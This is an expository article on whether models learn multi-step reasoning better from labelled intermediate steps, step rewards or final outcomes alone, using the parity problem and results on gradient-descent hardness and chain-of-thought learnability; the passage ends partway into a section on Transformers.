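# Learning Multi-Step Reasoning from Intermediate Steps or from Final Outcomes Alone

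## What the learner sees and what makes learning hard

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that build on one another, as in long multiplication or a mathematical proof. Developers who train a machine learning model on such a task must decide what feedback to give it. The model can imitate worked solutions, write its own solutions and have them graded either line by line or only on the result, or learn from questions paired only with their final answers. The choice matters a good deal for language models, which often write a chain of thought (intermediate text that leads up to the answer) before they answer. Checking every line takes far more human labour than checking only the last one, but developers have invested heavily in it because they believe it makes learning easier.

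How much easier it is to learn from intermediate steps than from final outcomes alone is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have given answers that look incompatible. A small puzzle with switches illustrates the question.

### Four kinds of feedback

In a parity problem, the input is $d$ bits, and the learner must report whether a fixed subset of $k$ of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. The learner is not told which bits are in the subset and has to infer them from data. For example, the input might be a row of eight switches, each on (1) or off (0), four of which have been secretly chosen. For any setting of the eight, the learner must report whether an odd or even number of the chosen four are on.

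Suppose the chosen switches are numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the input is 10111001. Those switches read 0, 1, 1, 1, which contain three 1s, so the answer is odd. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) splits the calculation into a tree of pairs. The first pair, 0 and 1, is odd, and the second pair, 1 and 1, is even. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so the correct solution has three steps, "odd, even, odd", and the last step is the answer.

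With answer-only labels, also called end-to-end supervision, the learner sees each input with its correct final answer. Step labels add the correct intermediate results. The learner must still infer which switches produced each result, but each result depends on only two earlier values.

The other two kinds of feedback are rewards, and they need an attempt to mark. The learner writes its own three steps. An outcome reward is one score for the whole attempt, given at its end. A step reward, or process reward, is a score for each step. Say the learner writes "even, odd, odd":

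| Feedback | Who writes the steps | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only labels | nobody | odd |
| Step labels | the teacher | odd, even, odd |
| Outcome reward | the learner | 1 |
| Step reward | the learner | 0, 0, 1 |

The attempt gets both pairs wrong, but the two mistakes cancel, so it receives the full outcome reward. The step rewards reflect both mistakes. They also give the last step a 1, because "odd" correctly combines the "even" and "odd" that the learner had already written. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, define step rewards for parity this way, judging each step against what would be correct given the step before it.

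Step labels and step rewards are both feedback about steps, but step labels show the learner correct steps, while step rewards only grade steps that the learner has found for itself. The difference seems small with switches, where a step has two possible values and the learner can infer "odd" from a 0 for "even". But a line in a mathematical argument could be almost anything, so a 0 rules out only one bad line, and the learner still has to come up with a good one.

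The two kinds of reward can also overlap, because a reward given once, at the end of an attempt, can still depend on the intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), one of the rewards for parity equals 1 only if the model's entire output is valid, meaning that it is either the complete correct chain or the correct answer alone.

### A few terms

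In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a state $s$ is the situation in which the learner has to choose. In the example, this is the eight bits plus any steps already written. An action $a$ is what the learner does next, here writing "odd" or "even". A policy $\pi$ is the learner's rule for choosing, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is one complete attempt, and the horizon $H$ is its number of steps, here three.

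Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write $r_h$ for the reward at step $h$ and define the outcome reward as the total, $R = r_1 + \cdots + r_H$. The average total that a policy earns is $J(\pi)$. This outcome reward can be more informative than a right-or-wrong mark on the answer. For example, if every correct step earns a point, $R$ is the number of correct steps. A mark on the answer alone also fits the definition, but only if every earlier step has a reward of zero, and then the step rewards contain no judgement of the intermediate work.

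Sample complexity is the number of examples (or attempts, for a learner trained by reward) needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. It does not include the computation needed to process them.

### Three sources of difficulty

A learner can fail because it has too few examples, which is the statistical difficulty. There are 70 ways to choose four switches out of eight, and any two different choices give different parities on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example with its answer therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After ten examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is 69/1024, or about 0.07.

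Parity is statistically easy because the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidate subsets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the general requirement as the logarithm of the number of candidates, which grows like $k \log d$ when $k$ of $d$ switches count. With 256 switches of which 128 count, there are about $2^{252}$ candidates, yet 262 random examples labeled only with the final answer are enough to identify the right one with probability above 99.9%.

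The learner still has to find the one surviving candidate, and trying all $2^{252}$ subsets is computationally infeasible. For parity, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a shortcut that treats each example as a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown per switch for whether that switch counts. A computer can solve these equations quickly by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations.

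Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the average error, and averages are nearly useless here. A guess with three of the four switches right and one wrong agrees with the truth on exactly half of all inputs, the same as random guessing, so being close to the answer does not reduce the average error. *From Approximation to Emergence* also has a theorem about statistical query algorithms, which can obtain only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance. Any such algorithm that learns arbitrary parities must make exponentially many queries or have an exponentially small tolerance.

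So "computationally hard" can mean hard for gradient descent or hard for every fast algorithm, which is a much stronger claim. Noise can make a problem that is hard in the first sense hard in the second sense too. If a small share of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination no longer works. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes the common conjecture that the computation needed in this case grows like $d^{ck}$ for some constant $c$, which is not much better than trying every subset. The number of examples needed is still only of order $k \log d$.

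The remaining difficulty, exploration, affects learners trained by reward. If no attempt earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce. Parity avoids this problem when only the final answer is rewarded, because a random guess is right half the time. The difficulty there is that the reward gives almost no information about which switches count. If every step must be right to earn the reward, random guessing succeeds once in 8 attempts on the small puzzle and once in $2^{127}$ on the version with 128 hidden switches.

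Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately created this situation. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a map with ten branches of ten nodes each, running out from a centre, and asked for the path to a given endpoint. The model never produced a correct path, so every reward and every update to the model was zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods meant to cope with scarce rewards. Two of those methods estimate step rewards by sampling continuations from partway through an attempt, but the continuations also failed, so the step rewards were zero too.

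Mixing in an equal share of smaller maps, with five branches of five nodes each, let the model learn the large maps from outcome rewards alone. Easier maps with only two branches did not work, because the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which is not enough on a map with ten branches. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, so the methods that failed here may work in other settings. The zero update is more certain, because it follows directly from how these algorithms compute updates.

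A theorem about one of these difficulties does not settle the others. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this precise for a simple class of language model policies. They count how many reward queries an algorithm makes and how many responses it samples from the model. They also measure coverage, which is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. An existing algorithm that deliberately seeks out novel responses needs only a modest number of reward queries, however large the coverage number is. But Foster and colleagues prove that the number of sampled responses, and with it the running time, must be at least the coverage number (or an exponential in the size of the rewards, if that is smaller). A learner can therefore need little reward data and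 still take impractically long to run. Learning parity by gradient descent also takes little data but a very long time, for a different reason.

### Shaping and hints

Machine learning took the practice of teaching through intermediate steps from animal training. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces it to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding successive approximations to the final act. Skinner first used the word "shaping" in print in 1951, in an article that explained how to train a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it, and picks a higher line once the dog does this often.

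This is a step reward, in the terms used above. The trainer grades movements the dog makes on its own, and the first line has to be low enough for the dog to cross by chance. The smaller maps in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment serve much the same purpose as that low first line.

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, applied the idea to neural networks. The task was to tell whether three simple shapes in an image, possibly rotated or enlarged, were all the same kind. Their network had a lower part that looked at each patch of the image and an upper part that combined the results. In one version, they gave the lower part "hints" by training it to name the shape in each patch. With 40,000 training images, this version had a test error of 3.1%, against 36.0% for the same structure without hints. Most of the standard methods they tried stayed near 50%, the error rate expected from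 guessing.

Gülçehre and Bengio trace this approach to shaping, as do Wies and colleagues for their own work. But a hint is a step label that gives the network the correct intermediate answer, which a trainer cannot give an animal.

They argued that the obstacle was largely optimisation, meaning that good solutions exist but training gets stuck before it reaches them. Their results only partly support this. The network without hints fitted its training images perfectly, and its test error fell to 12.4% when the training set doubled to 80,000, which looks more like a shortage of examples. But one variant without hints still had 50.1% error after 1.58 million freshly generated images, which is hard to blame on too little data. Both difficulties were probably present. Parity is a cleaner test case because a short calculation shows how few examples it needs, so any failure beyond that number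 must have some other cause.

### The puzzle

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple network can learn parity in a number of gradient updates polynomial in $d$ when trained with step labels, but needs exponentially many with answer-only labels. Three years later, in apparent contrast, Jia and colleagues proved that learning from outcome rewards needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon, provided the recorded attempts cover the relevant states and actions well enough. They suggest that if step rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

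The two theorems on the value of intermediate steps are compatible because they compare different things. Wies and colleagues compare two kinds of label and show that intermediate steps exponentially reduce the number of gradient updates needed to learn parity, even though a few hundred answer-only examples already determine the solution. Jia and colleagues compare two kinds of reward and show that both require nearly the same number of recorded attempts, under a coverage condition that removes the exploration problem by assumption. An "algorithmic limitation" can still be severe, since a network trained on parity by gradient descent with only final answers can train for an exponentially long time and do no better than random guessing.

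## Why gradient descent fails to learn parity from final answers

Gradient descent fails on parity because the gradient, which sets the direction of every update to a network, is almost the same no matter which switches the parity depends on. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* with a short argument about correlations.

### The gradient barely depends on the target

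Write the correct answer as $h(x) = +1$ when an even number of the chosen switches are on, and $-1$ when an odd number are. Take two different candidate subsets, with parities $h$ and $h'$, and multiply their answers. Any switch that belongs to both subsets cancels out, so the product is the parity of the switches that belong to only one of them. There is at least one such switch, and flipping it flips the product. The product is therefore $+1$ on exactly half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, so its average is zero:

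$$\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,h'(x)] = 0.$$

Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated.

Now let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $w$, and suppose that training minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_w(x) - h(x))^2$. Write $g(x)$ for the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. The gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_w(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)].$$

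Only the last term depends on the target. It is a list of correlations, one per parameter, between the target parity and a component $g_j$ of the derivative.

Because the candidate parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a function's components along perpendicular axes cannot add up to more than its total squared size. A function that correlates strongly with one parity therefore has little correlation left for the others. If there are $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, the average squared correlation with $g_j$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2]/|\mathcal{H}|$. Adding up over all the parameters gives the theorem:

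$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, w) \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

The variance measures how much the gradient at $w$ changes from one target to another, and $G^2$ bounds the average squared length of $g(x)$. The theorem covers any architecture with a differentiable output, and it applies to squared error and some common classification losses. A bigger network helps only if it makes $G$ exponentially large.

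In the eight-switch puzzle, which has 70 candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most $G/8.4$. With 32 switches, 16 of which count, there are 601,080,390 candidates, and the bound falls to about $G/24{,}500$. With 256 switches, 128 of which count, it is about $G/2^{126}$.

### From a weak signal to no learning

A learner with perfect arithmetic could in principle amplify even a tiny gradient signal, so a small signal alone does not prove that learning fails. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, closed this gap for a related family of periodic functions, and Wies and colleagues applied the same argument to parity.

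Suppose the learner receives each gradient with an error of up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon^3$ equals the bound on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, at any given $w$, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the targets have a true gradient within $\varepsilon$ of the average over all candidates. For these targets, the average is within the allowed error, so the learner may receive it instead of the true gradient, and it contains no information about the subset. After $n$ updates, at least a fraction $1 - n\varepsilon$ of the targets have led to exactly the same network. A single network cannot match many uncorrelated parities, so it gets about half of the answers wrong on a typical target.

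For 256 switches and $G = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is about $2^{-84}$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the argument rules out success in any number of updates much smaller than $2^{84}$. For 32 switches, the same calculation gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 1/844, so the theorem rules out only a few hundred updates. Wies and colleagues say that the number of candidates grows at least as fast as $e^d$, but this is a mistake because $d$ switches have only $2^d$ subsets. The number grows like $2^d/\sqrt{d}$, which is still exponential.

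Real training does much worse than that. Wies and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on answer-only labels with half of the switches counting. They recorded when its accuracy on unseen inputs first passed 60%:

| Switches | Candidate subsets | Average updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 185 |
| 10 | 252 | 843 |
| 12 | 924 | 4,049 |
| 14 | 3,432 | 31,160 |
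| 16 | 12,870 | 211,660 |
| 18 | 48,620 | 1,534,000 |
| 32 | 601,080,390 | no learning after over 2,000,000 |

Between 8 and 18 switches, the number of candidates grew about 700-fold and the number of updates about 8,000-fold. The update count for 18 switches is rough because it comes from three runs that varied widely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had similar difficulty with a much simpler network, which did no better than random guessing at around 30 switches.

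They also ran a version in which the network had to read the bits from small pictures. Each picture contained a line, and the answer was the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. When training also used the correct slope of each line, the network quickly learned the task. With only the final answer, it succeeded for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even with eight times as many updates. Without the slopes, the network must learn to read them and combine them at the same time, and in an idealised version of the task the signal shrinks even faster than for plain parity.

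Gülçehre and Bengio blamed a similar failure on training that gets stuck in bad solutions, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the cause is flat regions of the loss landscape. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example of such flatness, using the parity of all $n$ input bits and a tree-shaped model that can represent it. The model has no false minima of the usual kind (the theorem covers minima with the smallest possible parameters), so a downhill path always exists. But from one point, where the model has "halfway" learned the parity, every downhill path has order at least $n/2$, and a higher order means a flatter start.

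### Slightly more than $d$ examples are enough

The Transformer in Wies and colleagues' experiment had enough data. The 18 switches allow only 262,144 possible inputs, and the network processed about 49 million examples, at 32 per update, before it did better than chance.

Gaussian elimination needs very few. Take three switches, and let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be 1 for each switch that counts and 0 for the others. Suppose the input 110 has the answer odd, 011 has the answer odd, and 111 has the answer even. In arithmetic modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$, these examples are three equations:

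$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

Adding the first equation to the last gives $s_3 = 1$. Then $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, so switches 1 and 3 count.

For $d$ switches, the method needs $d$ equations, none of which follows from the others. Drawing $d + 10$ random examples provides them with probability above 99.9%. For 32 switches, that means 42 examples and tens of thousands of elementary operations, which a computer completes in a tiny fraction of a second.

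The method fails when some labels are wrong, because elimination adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of eight is wrong about 42% of the time. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) presents an algorithm that adds fewer equations but needs many more examples. It takes time $2^{O(d/\log d)}$, which is faster than trying every subset but still impractical for large $d$.

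### Learning from averages

Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which algorithms have access only to averages. As *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines it, the learner submits a query $\phi$, a function with values between 0 and 1, and receives a number within a tolerance $\tau$ of the function's true average. For parity, $\phi$ can depend on both the input and its label.

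For example, the learner might ask how often switch 3 is on and the answer is odd. The true average is 1/4 whether or not switch 3 counts, unless it is the only switch that does. Asking about pairs or triples of switches is just as useless, unless they are the whole subset. The learner could also ask how often the answer matches the parity of switches 2, 3, 5 and 8. The average is 1 if those are the right switches and 1/2 if they are not, so the query tests only one guess.

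Cleverer queries can test several guesses at once, but only up to a limit that follows from the argument from perpendicular axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a query with tolerance $\tau$ can test only about $1/\tau^2$ candidates, or 10,000 at a tolerance of 0.01. For 256 switches of which 128 count, a learner would need about $2^{238}$ such queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* concludes that statistical query algorithms cannot do much better than trying every subset.

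The gradient of the average error is an average over examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that gradient methods with approximate access to this gradient are therefore statistical query algorithms. Each update amounts to one query per parameter, so a network with 100 million parameters makes 100 million queries per update, which is negligible compared with $2^{238}$.

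Kearns designed the statistical query model to find algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, and it works well for that purpose. Random label errors shrink every correlation by the same factor but don't reduce it to zero, so a learner that uses only averages can correct for them. A great many algorithms fit the model. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) counts only a few that have no counterpart in it. Gaussian elimination has no counterpart because it needs individual examples with exact labels.

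Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave the first known example of a problem that can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not by a statistical query algorithm, which uses only averages. The problem is to learn parities restricted to the first $\log d \log\log d$ bits of the input.

### When few switches count

There are far fewer candidates when only a few switches count. If $k$ of the $d$ switches count and $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, there are roughly $d^k$ candidates, which is polynomial in $d$. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that gradient descent on an ordinary two-layer network learns these sparse parities from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, which matches the statistical query lower bound.

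This is feasible only for very small $k$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 256 switches it takes about 256 examples when two of them count, 65,536 when three do, 17 million when four do, and $2^{56}$ when eight do. Yet when four switches count, 38 random examples are enough to determine which ones with a probability above 99.9%. Gradient descent does still tolerate noise here. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that its results on sparse parity hold up when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong.

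### One fixed parity

The arguments so far assume that the target is drawn from a large collection, so they do not apply to a single parity known in advance, such as the parity of all $d$ switches. With only one candidate, the bound on the variance is just $G^2$, and a statistical query learner needs no queries to identify the target. In practice, standard training fails on this full parity too.

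Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fails in this way for one type of network. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) and random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added to each update. For any fixed parity over enough bits, training makes exponentially little progress unless the number of updates is exponential in the number of bits the parity depends on.

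The proof shows that the gradient is exponentially small at almost every random setting of the weights. The gradient is large at some settings, such as when all the relevant weights are equal, but noise in the updates moves the weights at random, and they are very unlikely to reach those settings. The theorem's constants are loose, so under ordinary conditions it gives a useful bound only for parities over many hundreds of bits, whereas real networks struggle with far fewer. It also uses a simplified linear loss. For squared error, Shoshani and Shamir could prove a similar result only for a network with a single unit.

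The starting weights matter a great deal. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity efficiently if each hidden weight starts at exactly $+1$ or $-1$. If the inputs are also $+1$ or $-1$, the weighted sum in a hidden unit equals $d$ minus twice the number of places where weights and inputs differ. Whether the number of differences is odd or even determines the parity of the input, so every hidden unit's sum encodes the answer from the start, and training only has to decode it. In one version of the result, a single step of gradient descent is enough.

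Perturbing these starting weights by order $1/d$ doesn't stop gradient descent from learning the full parity. But with Gaussian starting weights and the same architecture and loss, gradient descent does no better than random guessing after any polynomial number of updates. So a fixed parity can be easy to learn, but only from starting weights that suit it.

### Gradients from individual examples

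Practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from one example or a small batch instead of averaging the gradient over all the data. Wies and colleagues did this in their experiment. Such gradients contain the exact labels of particular inputs, which Gaussian elimination needs and averaging over all the data loses.

Abbe and Sandon designed a network, with carefully chosen starting weights, in which stochastic gradient descent can carry out the steps of any efficient algorithm. One of these is Gaussian elimination, which lets the network learn parity. The network is contrived, but its existence means that no theorem can show that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity for every network. Wies and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their exponential lower bound holds only for full gradient descent.

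There is still no proof that stochastic gradient descent fails to learn parity with ordinary networks. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) comes close. It proves that standard stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks cannot learn periodic functions of continuous inputs, which resemble parity, from a polynomial number of examples. The updates are mostly noise, so the weights move roughly like a random walk, which in a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to line up with the few directions the function depends on. Earlier results of this kind had to add artificial noise or change the algorithm.

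The evidence that ordinary stochastic gradient descent fails to learn parity on bits is still mainly experimental, but it is strong because the failures are consistent and begin at around 30 bits. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures. Identifying that class is an open problem.

### Tasks that no efficient algorithm learns from answers

Gaussian elimination solves parity, so Wies and colleagues also wanted a task that a network could learn from step labels but no polynomial-time algorithm could learn from answer-only labels. They relied on cryptography for this.

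A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were each decided by a coin toss, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs. Such a function is therefore impossible to learn efficiently from answers. If an efficient algorithm could study some examples and then predict the answers to new inputs with 51% accuracy, it would distinguish the function from a random one, because no algorithm can predict fresh coin tosses better than chance.

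Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from a long chain of simple steps. Each step uses a generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. The function starts with a secret key, stretches it, and keeps the left half if the first input bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. It repeats this on the kept half for each remaining input bit, and the answer is one bit of the final string. The answers look like coin tosses to someone who sees nothing else, although each step is easy to compute. Any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently also breaks down into simple operations, which is why labels for all the steps can make it learnable.

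In 2016, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz based the hardness of learning on a different assumption, about random $K$-SAT formulas. A $K$-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and each condition requires at least one of $K$ listed settings to hold. A random formula with enough conditions almost certainly has no solution, but certifying this appears to be hard. If no efficient algorithm can certify it, then there are quite simple functions that none can learn from final answers. Shamir gives the example of deciding whether a point satisfies all of several linear inequalities, where the number of inequalities grows with the dimension, however slowly.

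Both arguments rest on unproven assumptions, and proving either assumption would also settle whether P equals NP. The cryptographic argument is safer because it needs only one secure pseudorandom function to exist, so it would still hold if a particular cipher were broken or a conjecture about some other problem failed. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's argument relies on one family of problems, and a single efficient method for certifying random K-SAT formulas could invalidate it. Even if both arguments failed, the exponential lower bound for parity under full gradient descent would remain, because the variance argument needs no unproven assumption.

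## How labelled intermediate steps make parity learnable

When 128 of 256 switches count, a learner that sees only final answers must find the right subset among about $2^{252}$, and the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is right. Step labels break this search into small ones. If the learner also sees the parity of the first two switches that count, it can begin by finding that pair among only 32,640 possible pairs.

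### A tree of pairs

Wies and colleagues assume that half of the $d$ switches count and that $d/2$ is a power of 2. The tree from the eight-switch puzzle then extends to larger puzzles. They keep pairing up results until only the answer remains, which gives $d/2 - 1$ results in all, and write these after the input bits, level by level from the bottom of the tree.

In the eight-switch puzzle, where switches 2, 3, 5 and 8 count, the correct steps for the input 10111001 were "odd, even, odd". With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the whole sequence is

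$$\underbrace{1\,0\,1\,1\,1\,0\,0\,1}_{\text{input}}\;\underbrace{1\,0}_{\text{steps}}\;\underbrace{1}_{\text{answer}}$$

During training, the network reads the first ten symbols from left to right. The three predictions that matter should be 1 after the eighth symbol, 0 after the ninth and 1 after the tenth. The network still has to learn that the ninth symbol depends on the second and third, and that the eleventh depends on the ninth and tenth.

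The variance bound that rules out learning from final answers still applies to each of these steps, but it is too loose to rule out learning them. For the first step with 256 switches, it limits the part of the gradient that depends on the target to about $G/181$, compared with about $G/2^{126}$ for the full parity. A looser upper limit does not prove that the signal is strong, so Wies and colleagues needed a separate argument that training finds it.

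### Why a pair is easy

Let $s$ be the number of 1s in a pair of bits. Using $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd, the parity is $+1$ when $s = 0$, $-1$ when $s = 1$ and $+1$ again when $s = 2$. No straight line passes through these three points, but a parabola does:

$$2s^2 - 4s + 1.$$

The parity of two bits is a degree-two polynomial in their sum. (The polynomial in the paper's appendix has an arithmetic error, but the corrected one still has small enough coefficients for the proof.) The parity of $k$ bits changes sign $k$ times as the sum goes from 0 to $k$, so it needs a polynomial of degree at least $k$.

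The degree matters because of a theorem that Lifu Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 about recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of $m$ numbers, its hidden state, which it updates after each symbol:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + A e_{z_t}).$$

Here $e_{z_t}$ encodes the symbol the network has just read, and the network's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$. Training changes only $W$ and leaves the other weights at their random starting values. The theorem guarantees that such a network can learn any function that is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in a weighted sum of a few inputs. The bound on the number of updates grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the degree and the number of relevant inputs. Each step in the tree has degree 2 and two relevant inputs, however many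 switches there are. If the network has to go straight from the switches to the answer, $d/2$ inputs are relevant and the bound grows exponentially with $d$.

### Learning all the steps at once

The last step in the tree depends on earlier results that an untrained network can't yet produce. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by giving the network the correct earlier results during training, whatever it would have predicted itself. The three steps in the puzzle become three separate problems, and the network trains on all of them from the first update.

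At test time there is no teacher, and the network has to read its own results. If it writes 0 for the first pair in the example, the last step combines 0 with 0 and the answer comes out wrong. Wies and colleagues show that such errors add up slowly:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \sum_t P(\text{step } t \text{ wrong, given correct earlier steps}).$$

Suppose the network gets every step right on some input under teacher forcing. At test time its first result is then correct, so its second step receives the same value it would receive under teacher forcing. The second result is therefore correct too, and so are all the later ones. So the network can give a wrong answer only on inputs where it gets at least one step wrong under teacher forcing. The share of such inputs is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

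For 256 switches there are 127 steps. If each step is wrong on one input in 100,000, the final answer is wrong on at most 0.127% of inputs. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, and it is loose for parity, because two mistakes can cancel.

### The size of the guarantee

Together, these pieces give the theorem. A wide enough network reaches an average error below $\varepsilon$ over the course of training, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once the number of updates exceeds

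$$\tilde{O}\left(\left(\frac{\phi + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\phi$ measures the complexity of the steps and grows polynomially with $d$. The required width is polynomial too. With answer-only labels, the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$.

That lower bound holds for full gradient descent, whereas the theorem above is about stochastic gradient descent. Wies and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to full gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients, so that the two results concern the same algorithm and network and differ only in the labels.

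The polynomial is enormous, however. By the formula in the appendix, $\phi$ grows like $T^{24}$ for two-bit parities, where $T = \tfrac{3}{2}d - 2$ is the number of symbols the network reads. (The main text gives $\phi$ as order $d$, which does not match the appendix.) The number of updates therefore grows like $T^{48}$, which is about $10^{124}$ for 256 switches. Ignoring constants, the number of updates guaranteed to be enough with step labels is smaller than the lower bound for answer-only labels only when there are more than roughly 1,600 switches. The theorem establishes how the two cases scale, but it is of almost no use for predicting results on puzzles that anyone has trained a network on.

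### The 2022 experiment

Real training needed far fewer updates. Alongside their answer-only runs, Wies and colleagues trained the same Transformer, which was the size of the 12-layer language model BERT-base, with step labels on puzzles with up to 256 switches. Success again meant reaching 60% accuracy, but the exact threshold hardly matters, because accuracy usually jumped above 95% soon afterwards. At test time, the network trained with step labels had to write its own steps.

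| Switches | Results per example, including the answer | Updates with step labels | Updates with answer-only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 7 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 32 | 15 | 1,480 | not learned after over 2,000,000 |
| 64 | 31 | 11,000 | not learned after 100,000 |
| 128 | 63 | 58,330 | not learned after 100,000 |
| 256 | 127 | 720,160 | not learned after 100,000 |

With 16 switches, step labels cut the number of updates by a factor of more than 600. With 256 switches, the network with step labels was also still guessing at random after 100,000 updates, so the bottom row is less informative than it looks.

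With step labels, each doubling of the number of switches multiplied the number of updates needed by between 4 and 12. If growth were polynomial, that factor should approach a constant, but it was largest for the last doubling. The results are therefore compatible with polynomial growth but do not establish it. With answer-only labels, the number of updates clearly grew much faster, since going from just 14 to 16 switches multiplied it by seven.

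### Every function with an efficient program

The proof covers much more than parity. For each input length, a polynomial-time program corresponds to a polynomial-size circuit of logic gates that each combine a few bits. Wies and colleagues treat every gate as a step, order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, and append the gates' values to the input.

A plain sum of the inputs is no longer enough, because a gate may treat its inputs differently. Suppose a gate outputs 1 only if its first input is 1 and its second is 0. The inputs 10 and 01 have the same sum but need different outputs. Giving the inputs the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on solves this, because every combination then has its own number. For this gate the number is $n = z_1 + 2z_2$, and the polynomial

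$$-1 + n(n-2)(n-3)$$

equals $+1$ at $n = 1$ and $-1$ at 0, 2 and 3. A gate with $N$ inputs needs a degree below $2^N$, which stays constant as the problem grows because $N$ does.

If a network gets a label for every gate, it can therefore learn any function computable in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of updates. These functions include pseudorandom functions, which, if secure, cannot be learned from answers alone by any efficient algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

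Whoever labels every gate must know the circuit and could therefore compute the answers without training a network. For a pseudorandom function, the labels also reveal what the secret key was meant to hide. So the theorem shows that a network can learn a method from a teacher who already knows it, but does not provide a way to discover one.

Human-written solutions are a milder case, since people can work through a problem without having a circuit for all problems of its kind. But the theorem requires each step to depend on only a few earlier values, and the lines of a human-written solution may not meet that requirement. The theorem also requires many labels, one per gate for every training example. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of labelled steps could give a similar advantage.

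Teaching the network a programming language instead of a single function lets the same training work for many functions. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a small Transformer trained to execute MicroPy programs step by step. MicroPy is a simplified language that can express any computation, but someone still has to write each program.

### Parity in a single update

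The theorem is about a recurrent network, a much older design than the Transformers in the experiment. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) partly closes this gap with a proof for a simplified one-layer Transformer.

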